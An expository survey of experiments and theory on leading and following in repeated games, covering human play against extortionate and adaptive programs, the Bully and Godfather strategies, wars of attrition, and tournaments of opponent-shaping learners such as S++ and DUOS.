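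Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more. The imitator therefore never falls behind for more than a round. Producing less doesn't teach the imitator to do the same, because the firm that produces less earns less, and so the imitator doesn't copy it. About 16% of returning players opened with low quantities against the imitator, compared with 1% of first-timers, apparently hoping that it would copy them. No player reached an average of 1,296, even though a rounding error made the program produce about half a unit less than intended.

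This protection lowers the imitator's profits. Profits in its games fell over time for both sides, and it finished ahead of the people it played mostly by reducing their profits. Fictitious play, which people could lead, had the highest profits of any program, settling above 1,000 a round. A program that people can lead can therefore be the better choice for a designer who cares about the program's own earnings.

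### Money, and human partners

The internet players led more aggressively than the people in the laboratory, producing 48.7 units on average compared with 42.3. Dürsch and colleagues traced the gap to the laboratory players' pay, which depended on their results. When they ran the laboratory version with a fixed payment of 10 euros, the average rose to 47.7, and with no payment it was 48.5. Even when pay depended on results, people produced well above the equilibrium quantity.

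People seem to lead programs more readily than they lead each other. In an earlier duopoly experiment, people playing each other chose quantities that averaged about 9% below the equilibrium. People playing the programs averaged 33% above it, or 17% above in the paid laboratory sessions. The earlier experiment used a slightly different price formula and lasted 25 rounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may think it unfair to exploit another person, expect retaliation, or believe that people are harder to fool. However, Terracol and Vaksmann's column players tried to lead other people in a game where leading was the only way to reach their best outcome.

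### When the partner also models influence

The duopoly programs did not account for the possibility that a person was steering them. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play against a program that does. Each player in their game has two moves, and at the only equilibrium each plays one move a third of the time and the other two thirds. Both players have the same highest payoff, 100 points, and both would earn the same at equilibrium. One player, called the favoured player here, gets the 100 points from the move played more often at equilibrium, while the other gets them from the move played less often.

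The study fitted three learning rules to each person's choices: reinforcement learning, fictitious play and the influence model, which extends fictitious play to account for how the player's last move changed the partner's expectations. In the first experiment with people, 64 students played two blocks of 100 rounds against each other. The influence model was the best fit for most of them, and reinforcement learning for fewer than 10%. This agrees with the beliefs that Terracol and Vaksmann recorded in fixed pairs. But a good fit for the influence model doesn't prove teaching, because people can use what they know about their influence just to predict the partner's next move, without giving up anything to change it.

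The players in the unfavoured role picked the tempting move in 48% of rounds in the first block and 45% in the second, compared with an equilibrium share of 33%. Only 15% of them earned more than their opponent. Players whose choices best fitted the more sophisticated rules came closer to the equilibrium and lost by less, but they didn't earn significantly more in total.

Another 76 people played one block against a fictitious-play program and one against a program using the influence model. They knew their opponent was an algorithm that adapted to them. People in the favoured role earned more against fictitious play than against the influence program, so a program that takes account of its own influence on its opponent is harder to exploit. People in the unfavoured role earned about the same against both. Dürsch and colleagues describe a similar limit in earlier work by Shachat and Swarthout,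 where learning programs responded when people strayed from a mixed equilibrium, but too weakly to earn significantly more. In games like these, being able to read or influence an opponent brings little gain unless the payoffs leave room to earn more.

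## Whether people give way to a machine that leads

In theory, a person responding to a program that leads should give way whenever doing so earns more than resisting. Full cooperation is the best reply to an extortionate program in the prisoner's dilemma, yet many people resist. How much they resist depends on how long they play, what they know about the opponent and how much they lose by refusing.

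### Sixty rounds against an unidentified opponent

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each. The payoffs were those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. Students earned ten cents a point, plus a €10 fee for turning up. The instructions did not give the number of rounds or say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. The opponent was always one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, with factors of 3 and 1.5 in each pair.

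These averages are in points per round. The people's averages come from their take-home pay in games against the strong programs and from the enforced payoff line in games against the mild ones.

| Program | People | Program's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 16 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 14 | 2.08 | About 1.72 |
| Mild generosity (factor 1.5) | 14 | 2.35 | About 2.57 |
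| Strong generosity (factor 3) | 16 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

The extortionate programs finished ahead of every person they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more on average, even though they usually finished behind their human opponents. If the people had always cooperated, the strong extortionate program would have earned 3.73 and the generous ones 3.

People cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. The rate rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten against the generous programs, and from 30% to 40% against the extortionate ones, though the latter change could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generous ones.

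Students lost money by withholding cooperation from the strong extortionate program. A student who always cooperated with it would have made about €11.40 from the game, and one who always defected would have made €6. The students made €7.65 on average. Each drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation lowered the student's payoff by 0.11 points a round and the program's by 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe withheld cooperation as costly punishment. More than half of the students reported afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

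They also argue that slow learning can't explain the gap, because the four programs were equally complex and rewarded cooperation about equally. The rewards are similar in the long run, but the opening rounds are very different. A cautious student who faces an extortionate program sees only defection until they cooperate first. The generous programs open with cooperation, and the strong one resumes it about a third of the time after both players have defected.

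A simple habit of replying in kind would turn this difference into a large gap in cooperation. Students cooperated in 81% of rounds after their opponent had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. A player who kept to those two rates without learning would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the observed gap. Some of this match is built in, because the rates come from the same games, and replying in kind may itself be a way of insisting on fairness. But people need not have recognised extortion and decided to punish it to produce this result.

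### Five hundred rounds against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the students in Germany had too little time to learn and might have thought they were playing a person. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, they ran the game with 256 students at Zhejiang University, using the same payoffs and the two strong programs, and paid each student according to their total score.

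Half of the students played at least 60 rounds and half at least 500, after which each further round had a 10% chance of being the last. The experimenters told half of each group that they would play "a fixed computer program" and the other half only that they would play a fixed opponent. With two programs, this made eight groups of 32. The table shows which program earned more:

| | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
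|---|---|---|
| At least 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generous |
| At least 500 rounds | Extortionate | Generous |

In the 500-round groups that knew they were playing a machine, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. The payoff lines imply that people earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. Compared with generosity, extortion earned the program about 0.7 points more a round and the person about 1.1 less.

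People cooperated about equally often with the two programs, in 68% of rounds against the extortionate one and 65% against the generous one. Against the extortionate program, the rate rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortionate program averaged more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns in half of its matches, and the generous program did so in none. In the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points, well short of the 3.73 it would have earned if people had always cooperated.

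The generous program's poor results also partly explain the reversal. Individual cooperation rates varied much more against the generous program (a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 20), and when a person keeps defecting, a generous program earns 0.69 points a round while an extortionate one earns 1.

### Which difference reversed the result

The two experiments took place in different countries, and Wang and colleagues also gave people a practice game and paper for recording every round. These differences in students and procedure probably don't explain the reversal, because Wang and colleagues' 60-round groups that didn't know about the program reproduced the German result.

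Extortion came out ahead only when people both knew about the program and played 500 rounds. In the 500-round group that did not know, cooperation with the extortionate opponent fell over time. Over 60 rounds, knowing about the program removed generosity's advantage but did not put extortion ahead.

It is harder to say what the students learned from being told that their opponent was "a fixed computer program". They could infer that they weren't playing a person, who might be greedy or deserve to be taught a lesson. They could also infer that the opponent's behaviour wouldn't change, so refusing couldn't win them better terms. The other students were also told that their opponent was fixed, but they could easily have taken this to mean that they would face the same opponent throughout. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a person who uses a fixed strategy the same way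 as a computer.

People may treat an opponent they know is a program as part of the environment, exploiting it where it yields and putting up with it where it doesn't. This would reconcile the effect of disclosure with the duopoly experiments in the previous section, where people who knew they were playing a program played much more aggressively against it than people play against each other.

### Leaders who can afford resistance

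A program can hold to extortion for 500 rounds because losing points doesn't bother it. A person who extorts has to decide whether the resistance is worth it. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds of the same game, again at ten cents a point and without announcing the length. In 15 pairs there was no prize for winning. In 18 pairs one randomly chosen player could earn €10 extra by finishing at least 10% ahead, and both players knew who it was. In the other 18, either player could win the €10 in that way. This was a large prize, since 49 rounds of mutual cooperation pay each player €14.70. (Every player could also earn €5 if the pair did well enough together.)

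| | No prize | Prize for one player | Prize for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average points per round, without the prize | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

Ten of the 18 players with a private claim to the prize won it. Becks and Milinski classified 19 players in the two prize groups as extortioners. Their partners often responded by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative over the game. Their earnings excluding the prize were lower than those of the generous players in the group that had no prize, but much higher once the prize was included.

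The prize paid leaders enough to keep going despite their partners' resistance, but it didn't make partners more willing to give way, and both players' income from the game fell. The classification also makes extortion look somewhat more successful than it was, because it counted only players who finished at least 10% ahead and left out anyone who tried to extort and failed.

Power over the partner does more to weaken resistance. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student, the central player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas against two others at the same time for 60 rounds. In some groups, a fourth student sat idle and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the two partners for the idle student. The 167 students earned the usual ten cents a point and a €10 fee.

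| | Central player's points per game | Partners' points per game |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange possible (17 groups) | 2.07 | 1.88 |
| Exchange possible (29 groups) | 2.43 | 1.94 |
| Exchange possible, central player extorts (13 groups) | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Exchange possible, central player doesn't extort (16 groups) | 2.21 | 2.21 |

Of the 29 central players who could exchange partners, 13 extorted, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not. The extortioners gained about 2.8 points over the mutual-defection payoff for every point their partners gained over it, close to the strong program's factor of 3. The extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%.

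Players lose more by refusing to give way when they can be replaced. In the ordinary game, a person who refuses can still earn 1 point a round by defecting. Here, partners who cooperated half the time or less had a 51% chance of being replaced at the next opportunity, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. Replaced partners then earned nothing for at least ten rounds. Few partners opposed an extortioner, and the central players soon replaced most of those who did. Many of the replaced students said in questionnaires that they regretted their early choices.

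We should be careful comparing extortioners with the rest, because the central players chose whether to extort. Some may have done so because they happened to have obliging partners. The comparison between groups with and without the option to extort is sounder, since the experimenters decided which groups had it.

Milinski (2021), in *Extortion*, concludes from these and similar experiments that about 40% of people may be potential extortioners "disguised as nice folks". But the share depends heavily on the situation, and it was only one in 17 among central players who couldn't replace anyone.

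### Games in which giving way is an equilibrium

Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma has a weakness apart from the partner's feelings. If the partner always cooperates, an extortioner can earn even more by always defecting. To prevent this, the partner would have to tolerate a certain amount of defection and punish any more. A partner who looks only at the last round can't do that, since one defection looks the same whether the leader defects rarely or often.

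D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this with 112 students in Trento in a trust game. The first player decides whether to trust the second, and the second decides whether to honour that trust. These illustrative payoffs reproduce the experiment's thresholds: both players get 4 if the second honours the first's trust, the first gets 0 and the second gets 6 if the second betrays it, and both get 1 if the first doesn't trust. The first player does better by trusting as long as the second honours trust more than a quarter of the time. If the second honours it half the time and the first still trusts every round, the second averages 5 and the first averages 2.

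Students played at least 20 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners every round. In some sessions, the first player saw how often the current partner had honoured trust in all earlier rounds, and in the others, only the partner's last move. This difference matters to an extortioner because, if first players trust only those who honoured trust the last time, a second player who does so half the time is trusted only half the time and averages 3 instead of 5.

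| Second players who averaged more than 4 | Partners saw the overall record | Partners saw only the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing round by round | 10 of 29 | 0 of 27 |
| Submitting a strategy for a computer to play | 17 of 29 | 0 of 27 |

First players who could see their partner's record gave way fairly readily. All of those whom D'Arcangelo and colleagues could classify were willing to trust someone who sometimes betrayed, and most often they required the partner to have honoured trust at least half the time. About 20% would accept a partner who did so only a quarter of the time, which leaves the first player with nothing to gain from trusting. In the ultimatum game, to which Press and Dyson compare extortion, rarely more than 10% of people accept the worst offers. D'Arcangelo and colleagues conclude that fairness matters considerably less in their game. Some second players also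 tried to extort when partners could see only the last move, and those attempts reduced cooperation.

Chicken suits a stubborn leader better than either of the other games, because one player driving on while the other swerves is already an equilibrium of a single round. The partner doesn't need the leader's overall record either, because a stubborn leader drives on in every round.

In chicken, a person who refuses to swerve and crashes gives up half a point and takes 2.5 points from the leader. This ratio is five to one, compared with 2.6 to one in Hilbe and colleagues' 2014 experiment, so a person who resents the leader's share has more reason to crash. But a person who wants money should swerve sooner in chicken than they would cooperate with an extortioner, because the loss from crashing is immediate and certain.

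Few experiments put people against a program that always drives on, so the strength of these two motives in chicken remains uncertain. The closest is *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken against computerised opponents in 16 conditions. Explaining their choices required a model that included trust as well as payoffs. If trust also matters against a Bully, early crashes could make people less cooperative later, as well as teach them that swerving is the better response.

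### Machines that lead without talking

Jacob Crandall's group has tested programs that look for a good outcome while they play and may switch between leading and following. Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, had 48 people play two games without talking or knowing who or what their partner was. Each player received $5 for taking part and up to $15 more in proportion to their score.

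The first game, which lasted 54 rounds, was a maze whose outcomes form a prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 16 if they cooperate and 7 if they both defect, while a lone defector earns 22 and the partner 0. In the second, which lasted 51 rounds, players took turns picking three blocks each from nine. The three squares together are worth 40 points, the triangles 10, the red blocks 23 and the blue blocks 17. Three blocks that differ in both colour and shape are worth 18. A player whose blocks don't form one of these sets loses points.

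Twelve people played CFR, a program that works out a strategy by simulating games against itself and is successful in poker. Another 12 played mega-S++, which chooses among ready-made strategies, including offers backed by threats, and drops those that earn less than its target. The remaining 24 played each other. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs of each kind were playing in each way at the end. A half appears to mark a pair that fitted two outcomes.

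| | Two people | Person and mega-S++ | Person and CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: both cooperate | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Maze: both defect | 7.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Maze: one side dominates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocks: equal shares | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Blocks: one side always takes red, the other blue | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Blocks: one side always takes the squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Pairs missing from a column reached some other outcome.)

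Domination was rare in the maze, where a person who refuses to be exploited earns 7 instead of 0. In the block game, nobody settled for the triangles, worth 10, when the mixed set was worth 18. Several pairs settled on red and blue, where the weaker side earns only one point less than with the mixed set. These silent learners mostly failed to lead people to better outcomes, and they seldom managed to exploit them. When mega-S++ spoke its plans and threats aloud through a small robot, nine of 12 people came to take turns with it over the squares, though in two other pairs one side always took the squares.

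Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, had people play a similar block game with S#, a program that controlled a robot arm. The game lasted 15 rounds, though participants didn't know this, and the researchers paid them what they earned. S# belongs to the same family as mega-S++ and starts with high aspirations. In the early rounds it usually tries either to take the squares every time or to take turns with them, and it considers the safe mixed sets only after its more ambitious plans have failed.

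Pairs of people who couldn't talk generally settled on the mixed sets, earning $0.67 each per round. People facing a completely silent robot cooperated with it in only about a quarter of rounds, and three of 12 managed to take turns with it for any length of time. In many rounds both sides tried for the squares and lost money. Across all the conditions in which the robot didn't announce its strategy, people earned $0.46 a round and the robot earned $0.76. Both earned more when the robot announced its strategy, with people earning $0.76 and the robot $1.04.

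To find out whether people were resisting the robot or its strategy, Whiting and colleagues seated ten more people opposite a human assistant who secretly picked the blocks that S# chose. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. These pairs fought significantly more than ordinary pairs, and the participants earned about half as much as people in ordinary pairs did. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the strategy was the main cause, but note that the robot's identity could still have contributed.

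This seems to conflict with the Chinese experiment, where knowing about the program mattered. But S#, unlike the extortionate programs, learns. When people held out, S# lowered its aspirations and eventually considered fairer outcomes, so resisting it could raise their payoffs, which refusing to cooperate with a fixed extortioner never does. A 15-round game also gives people who know they face a machine little time to find out how it will respond.

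### Fairness, teaching or slow learning

People who refuse to follow a leader may dislike the unequal outcome. They may also be trying to teach the leader in return, hoping it will settle for less. Or they may not have discovered that giving way would earn them more.

Some evidence supports slow learning as an explanation. When people knew they faced an extortionate program, their cooperation kept rising over 500 rounds. The program's random moves also hide what cooperation is worth, though not very well. Someone who switches from mutual defection to steady cooperation with the strong extortionate program is ahead on average by the third round, and after ten rounds has about a 90% chance of having earned more than by continuing to defect. The benefit is much harder to see for someone who keeps switching between moves. But slow learning alone can't explain why cooperation fell over 500 rounds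 when people didn't know they faced a program.

Teaching fits the effect of disclosure, because there is no point in teaching a fixed program. It also fits Terracol and Vaksmann's finding that people with a fixed partner give up payoff to influence that partner. However, a teacher should eventually stop if teaching has no effect, and the 500-round group that didn't know about the program had hundreds of rounds to notice this.

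Fairness can explain that persistence, since someone who objects to being exploited by a person has no reason to object less over time. It also explains the effect of disclosure if people don't expect fairness from a machine. The evidence so far suggests that lasting resistance is more likely to come from fairness or a habit of replying in kind, while inexperience explains some of the early resistance. But none of these experiments separates fairness from the wish to teach the opponent, because telling people that they face a fixed program weakens both motives.

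An experimenter could separate them by keeping the program the same and changing only what people believe about it:

| What people believe about the leader | If they care about fairness | If they are teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A person who can change strategy | Resist | Resist |
| A person who has committed to a fixed strategy and keeps the winnings | Resist | Give way |
| A program that adapts and keeps nothing | Give way | Resist |
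| A fixed program that keeps nothing | Give way | Give way |

If slow learning were the only cause, all four groups would resist at first and then give way at about the same speed. *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior* already uses part of this design in the game of chicken. Everyone plays 150 rounds against the same artificial agent, but half believe it is the experimenter in the next room and half know it is a computer.

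Showing people the average payoffs for cooperating and defecting before they start would remove most of the need to learn, so any remaining resistance would have to come from another motive. Announcing the last round would also help, because a refusal in that round can't be an attempt to teach the leader but could still come from resentment. Researchers could also ask people before each move what they expect the leader to do next, as Terracol and Vaksmann did. Someone who refuses while expecting the leader to carry on as before isn't trying to teach it.

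## What happens when both sides try to lead

Bully earns 3.5 in chicken only if its partner gives way. When two Bullies meet, both drive on in every round and earn 1 each, though either would earn 1.5 by swerving while the other drove on. Against Bully, Godfather swerves in the first round, then punishes Bully by driving on. Bully never changes, so both earn 1 in every round from the second. Two Godfathers swerve from the start and earn 3 each.

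The table shows the row player's long-run average in each pairing. The figure for two followers is the midpoint of 1.5 and 3.5, because chance usually decides which of them gives way.

| | Against Bully | Against Godfather | Against a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Godfather | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Follower | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Whether a Bully does better than a follower therefore depends on how common Bullies are. If a share *b* of partners are Bullies and the rest are followers, a Bully averages 3.5 − 2.5*b* and a follower averages 2.5 − *b*. The Bully does better when *b* is below two thirds, and at two thirds both average 1.83.

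If players copied whichever strategy was earning more, the population would drift towards two thirds Bullies, whether it started with more or fewer. Everyone would then average 1.83, compared with 2.5 in a population of only followers. That share of Bullies is lower when followers cooperate better with each other. Littman and Stone's pairs of Q-learners with memory averaged 2.87, and with followers like those, Bully earns more than following only while fewer than about 56% of partners are Bullies.

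Adding Godfathers makes bullying less attractive, because Bully can't exploit them. Godfather earns more than Bully if there are fewer than four followers per Godfather, and more than a follower if followers outnumber Bullies. In a population of 10% Bullies, 20% Godfathers and 70% followers, Godfather averages 2.80, Bully 2.75 and a follower 2.50.

Two Bullies clash only in games where each player wants the other to give way. In assurance, both cooperate and earn 3 each.

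### A war of attrition

A Bully program can crash forever, but a person or a more flexible program can give up, so each side has a reason to hold out in case the other gives up first. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) studies two equally patient players who each think there is some chance that the other is committed to leading whatever happens. It proves that as rounds become shorter, play comes to resemble a war of attrition, in which both players keep losing payoff until one drops out. In one example, both earn 0 a round until one gives up. That player then earns 1 a round, and the other earns 2.

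The result also covers chicken, because the leader's best outcome there holds the partner to its security level. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.99. A player who holds out for one more round loses half a point, because a crash gives 1 point and swerving gives 1.5. If the partner gives way in that round, the player gains 2 points in every later round, which is worth about 200 points after discounting. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the partner has at least a 0.25% chance of giving way in each round.

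In equilibrium, each player gives way at the rate that leaves the partner indifferent between holding out and giving way. If the rate were higher, the partner would always hold out, and if it were lower, the partner would give way at once. At this rate, one player or the other gives way in about 0.5% of rounds, so the crashes last about 200 rounds on average.

If two players with the same reputation both try to lead, each can expect 1.5 a round, the same as if they had swerved from the beginning while the other went straight. The losses from the long run of crashes cancel out the winner's gains. They would average 2.5 if they tossed a coin to decide who leads, and 3 if both swerved.

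If their reputations differ, the player who seems less likely to be stubborn gives way first. Each round of holding out raises the partner's estimate that a player is stubborn by about 0.25% of its current value. At that rate, an estimate that starts at 1% takes about 1,840 rounds to reach certainty, and one that starts at 5% takes about 1,200. In equilibrium both estimates must reach certainty at the same time, because nobody gives way just before the partner is bound to. The player at 1% therefore swerves in the first round with probability 80%. If it doesn't swerve, the partner's estimate rises to 5%, the same as the estimate for the other player. The expected payoff is about 3.1 a round for the player who started at 5% and 1.5 for the other.

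A player who loses more in a crash is also likely to give way first. If crashing lowers one player's payoff by a full point more than swerving does, instead of half a point, that player will hold out only if its partner gives way twice as often. The partner's reputation for stubbornness then grows twice as fast. If both players' reputations start at 1%, the player who loses more swerves immediately with probability 90%.

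If only one player could possibly be stubborn, there is no war of attrition. Atakan and Ekmekci proved that, between two equally patient players, this player earns close to the most it could get from leading, provided both are patient enough. The reputation theorems in the section on Bully instead needed a partner who plays only once or is much less patient than the leader.

Their result extends to games like assurance if the players take turns within each round. Without turns, a patient partner may be too afraid of punishment to cooperate. When the leader moves second, it can see that the partner has cooperated. Punishing the partner then would immediately lower the leader's payoff and ruin its reputation, so the partner has little reason to fear punishment.

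The war reduces payoffs so much partly because neither player can bind itself to an agreement. Atakan and Ekmekci contrast their result with earlier work by Abreu and Pearce, in which players announce their demands truthfully and can sign binding contracts. In that setting, payoffs match the Nash bargaining solution, which in chicken is 3 each.

### Giving up at the same time

A designer could program a leader to try leading first and follow if that fails. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, made this a formal requirement. The program first teaches with a strategy that earns close to the best possible payoff against the partners it is meant to teach. If its average payoff falls short, it switches to a strategy that does equally well against a class of teachers. How soon it switches depends on the risk of error the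 designer accepts, which Knobbout and Vreeswijk call a measure of stubbornness.

They also require the teaching half to work against the following half, and vice versa. If two copies meet and one keeps teaching while the other switches to following, they converge on a Nash equilibrium. But this requirement alone doesn't ensure that the copies end up in different roles. Both may keep teaching but aim for different outcomes, or both may switch to following.

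A fixed deadline makes this worse. Suppose two copies drive on in chicken for 150 rounds, then both give up and switch to fictitious play. Each has seen the other drive on 150 times, so both swerve for about 150 rounds, until each has seen the other swerve as often as drive on. From then on they alternate between crashing together and swerving together, for an average payoff of 2. Powers and Shoham's MetaStrategy avoids this because it gives up at a random time.

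### Which leaders do well in tournaments

In a tournament, a leader plays both followers and other leaders. Crandall's 2014 tournaments, described in the section on Godfather, had eight entrants. Godfather and Bully were fixed leaders. Two versions of Powers and Shoham's Manipulator led for 150 rounds, then switched to best-responding if leading did not work well enough. S++ and EEE++ could switch between leading and following throughout the game, and the last two entrants were learners.

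Unlike Littman and Stone's Bully, Crandall's demands the enforceable outcome that gives it the highest payoff and punishes a partner that refuses. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, so his Bully and Godfather make the same offer. They differ in games like chicken, where Bully demands that the partner swerve.

Godfather led S++ over the first 100 rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). By 1,000 rounds, S++ and EEE++ had higher average payoffs than all the others. Over the last 1,000 of 50,000 rounds, S++ and EEE++ matched the strongest learner from earlier studies. A good fixed offer therefore works quickly, but its advantage fades as the other players learn.

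*Cooperating with Machines* (2017) compared many more algorithms, ranking 25 of them on six measures in games with two moves per player, at three game lengths. The table gives two leaders' ranks, with 1 the best, on two of the measures, average payoff against all partners and worst-case performance.

| | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully, average payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 |
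| Bully, worst case | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Godfather, average payoff | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Godfather, worst case | 11 | 16 | 23 |

Across all measures and game lengths, Bully's average rank was 4.8 and Godfather's was 15.3. Bully had the highest average payoff in the longest games, even though its worst-case rank had dropped to 20th. We would expect this of a leader that profits from every partner who gives way and does badly against those who never do.

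The two tournaments seem to give conflicting results for Godfather, but their entrants differed. Most of Crandall's eight entrants could link their last move to what followed, which Godfather requires of a partner. The larger tournament included fictitious play and regret-minimising algorithms, which Godfather can't teach to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The number of Bullies also matters, and one among 25 algorithms is well below the threshold of two thirds.

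S++ also did best in the larger comparison, ranking near the top on every measure at every game length. Programs like S++ can follow a partner that won't adapt and lead one that will, so two of them can settle which one leads. In Crandall's tournaments, the Manipulators also switched roles, but they tried their strategies one after another and started from a single offer, so errors about the partner's payoffs hurt them almost as much as they hurt the fixed leaders.

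Switching often doesn't always help. Crandall also tested simpler versions of these programs, which tried so many strategies early in the game that partners couldn't make sense of their behaviour or settle on a compromise. The improved versions tried fewer strategies at first, beginning with the most ambitious. Within 1,000 rounds, their average payoff was within 0.05 of what the best single strategy would have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

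Starting with ambitious strategies has a drawback against a stubborn leader. EEE++ took longer than the simpler EEE to give way to Bully, and earned less than EEE over the first 100 rounds. But some partners also take a long time to give way. In chicken, the strategy that was best against one learning program after 100 rounds was no longer best after 1,000, because the program accepted the better offer only after seeing it for many rounds.

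### A learned rule among other leaders

None of these tournaments included programs trained to shape their partners. In a 2026 preprint, Lee and colleagues held a tournament for such programs and introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). They trained a neural network to produce the update rule for DUOS, whereas researchers had designed LOLA's by hand.

DUOS plays a series of 20-round matches against the same partner. After each match, the network receives the moves both players made, its own rewards and its own payoff table. It then adjusts the probability of each move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. It is never given the partner's payoffs, strategy or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise its total payoff over 100 matches, starting each time from a random strategy.

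Lee and colleagues first put 40% of the training weight on the rule's games against copies of itself, 40% on games against naive learners, and 10% each on games against partners that almost always cooperate and partners that almost always defect. They then ran six more rounds of training. In each, they trained a new opponent to exploit the current rule and added it to the mix, along with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

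When two copies of the rule played each other in training, each received the average of their payoffs. This directly rewarded joint success, so it is less surprising that the copies learned to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and nearly always by the end.

The tournament covered four matrix games (the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, chicken and stag hunt) and the Coin Game. M-FOS, SHAPER and a naive learner played all five. POLA, a refinement of LOLA, played the four matrix games, as did a version of LOLA that infers its partner's strategy from the partner's moves. Reciprocator, which shapes its partner through rewards tied to the partner's payoffs, played four of the five games, and two other methods played one or two. Each pair in the matrix games played 128 series of 50 consecutive matches.

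For chicken and stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. The last column counts the opponents that DUOS outscored when the two played each other.

| Game | Rank by average payoff | Pairings won |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Matching pennies | 2nd of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Chicken | 3rd of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Stag hunt | 5th of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Coin Game | 3rd of 5 | 2 of 4 |

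Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst 0, then averaged them. Among the four methods that played all five games, DUOS came first (0.82), followed by SHAPER (0.71), M-FOS (0.61) and the naive learner (0.39).

Outscoring opponents in individual pairings doesn't guarantee a high average. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS lost most of its pairings by about 0.2 points a round, but it had the highest average across all opponents, at 2.18, compared with 1.96 for LOLA in second place. In stag hunt, DUOS outscored every opponent but had only the fifth-highest average, because a player can outscore its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the larger payoff for hunting stag together.

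Much of DUOS's lead in the prisoner's dilemma came from exploiting the naive learner, against which DUOS averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.90. If we leave out every entrant's games against the naive learner, DUOS still leads LOLA, 1.93 to 1.83.

By the final match, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. As a control, Lee and colleagues replayed these games with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match onward. This time, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds in the final match, and DUOS earned 1.37 a round instead of 4.39. The final strategy gives the learner very little reason to cooperate, so the changes DUOS made to its strategy from match to match made the learner cooperate. Against the changing strategy, the learner earned less than the 1 a round it could have guaranteed by always defecting, and less than the 1.15 it earned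 against the fixed strategy.

The control doesn't show which changes mattered. Lee and colleagues also found no shaping in the Coin Game, where the learned rule behaved almost exactly like an ordinary learning rule. They attribute this to the limited form they gave the rule.

In chicken, the leaders crashed into each other. In this version of the game, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. The table shows the row player's payoff per round against some of its opponents, and its average over all six.

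| | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against the naive learner | Against DUOS | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 0.06 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | 0.26 | – | 3.92 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Naive learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| DUOS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 3.51 | – | 1.52 |

M-FOS and SHAPER each scored nearly 4 a round against the naive learner but almost nothing against each other. The naive learner yielded to both and finished second in the game, ahead of both and just above DUOS. Before Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, DUOS had ranked first of six and the naive learner fourth, so adding one more leader that doesn't yield was enough to put the naive learner ahead of DUOS.

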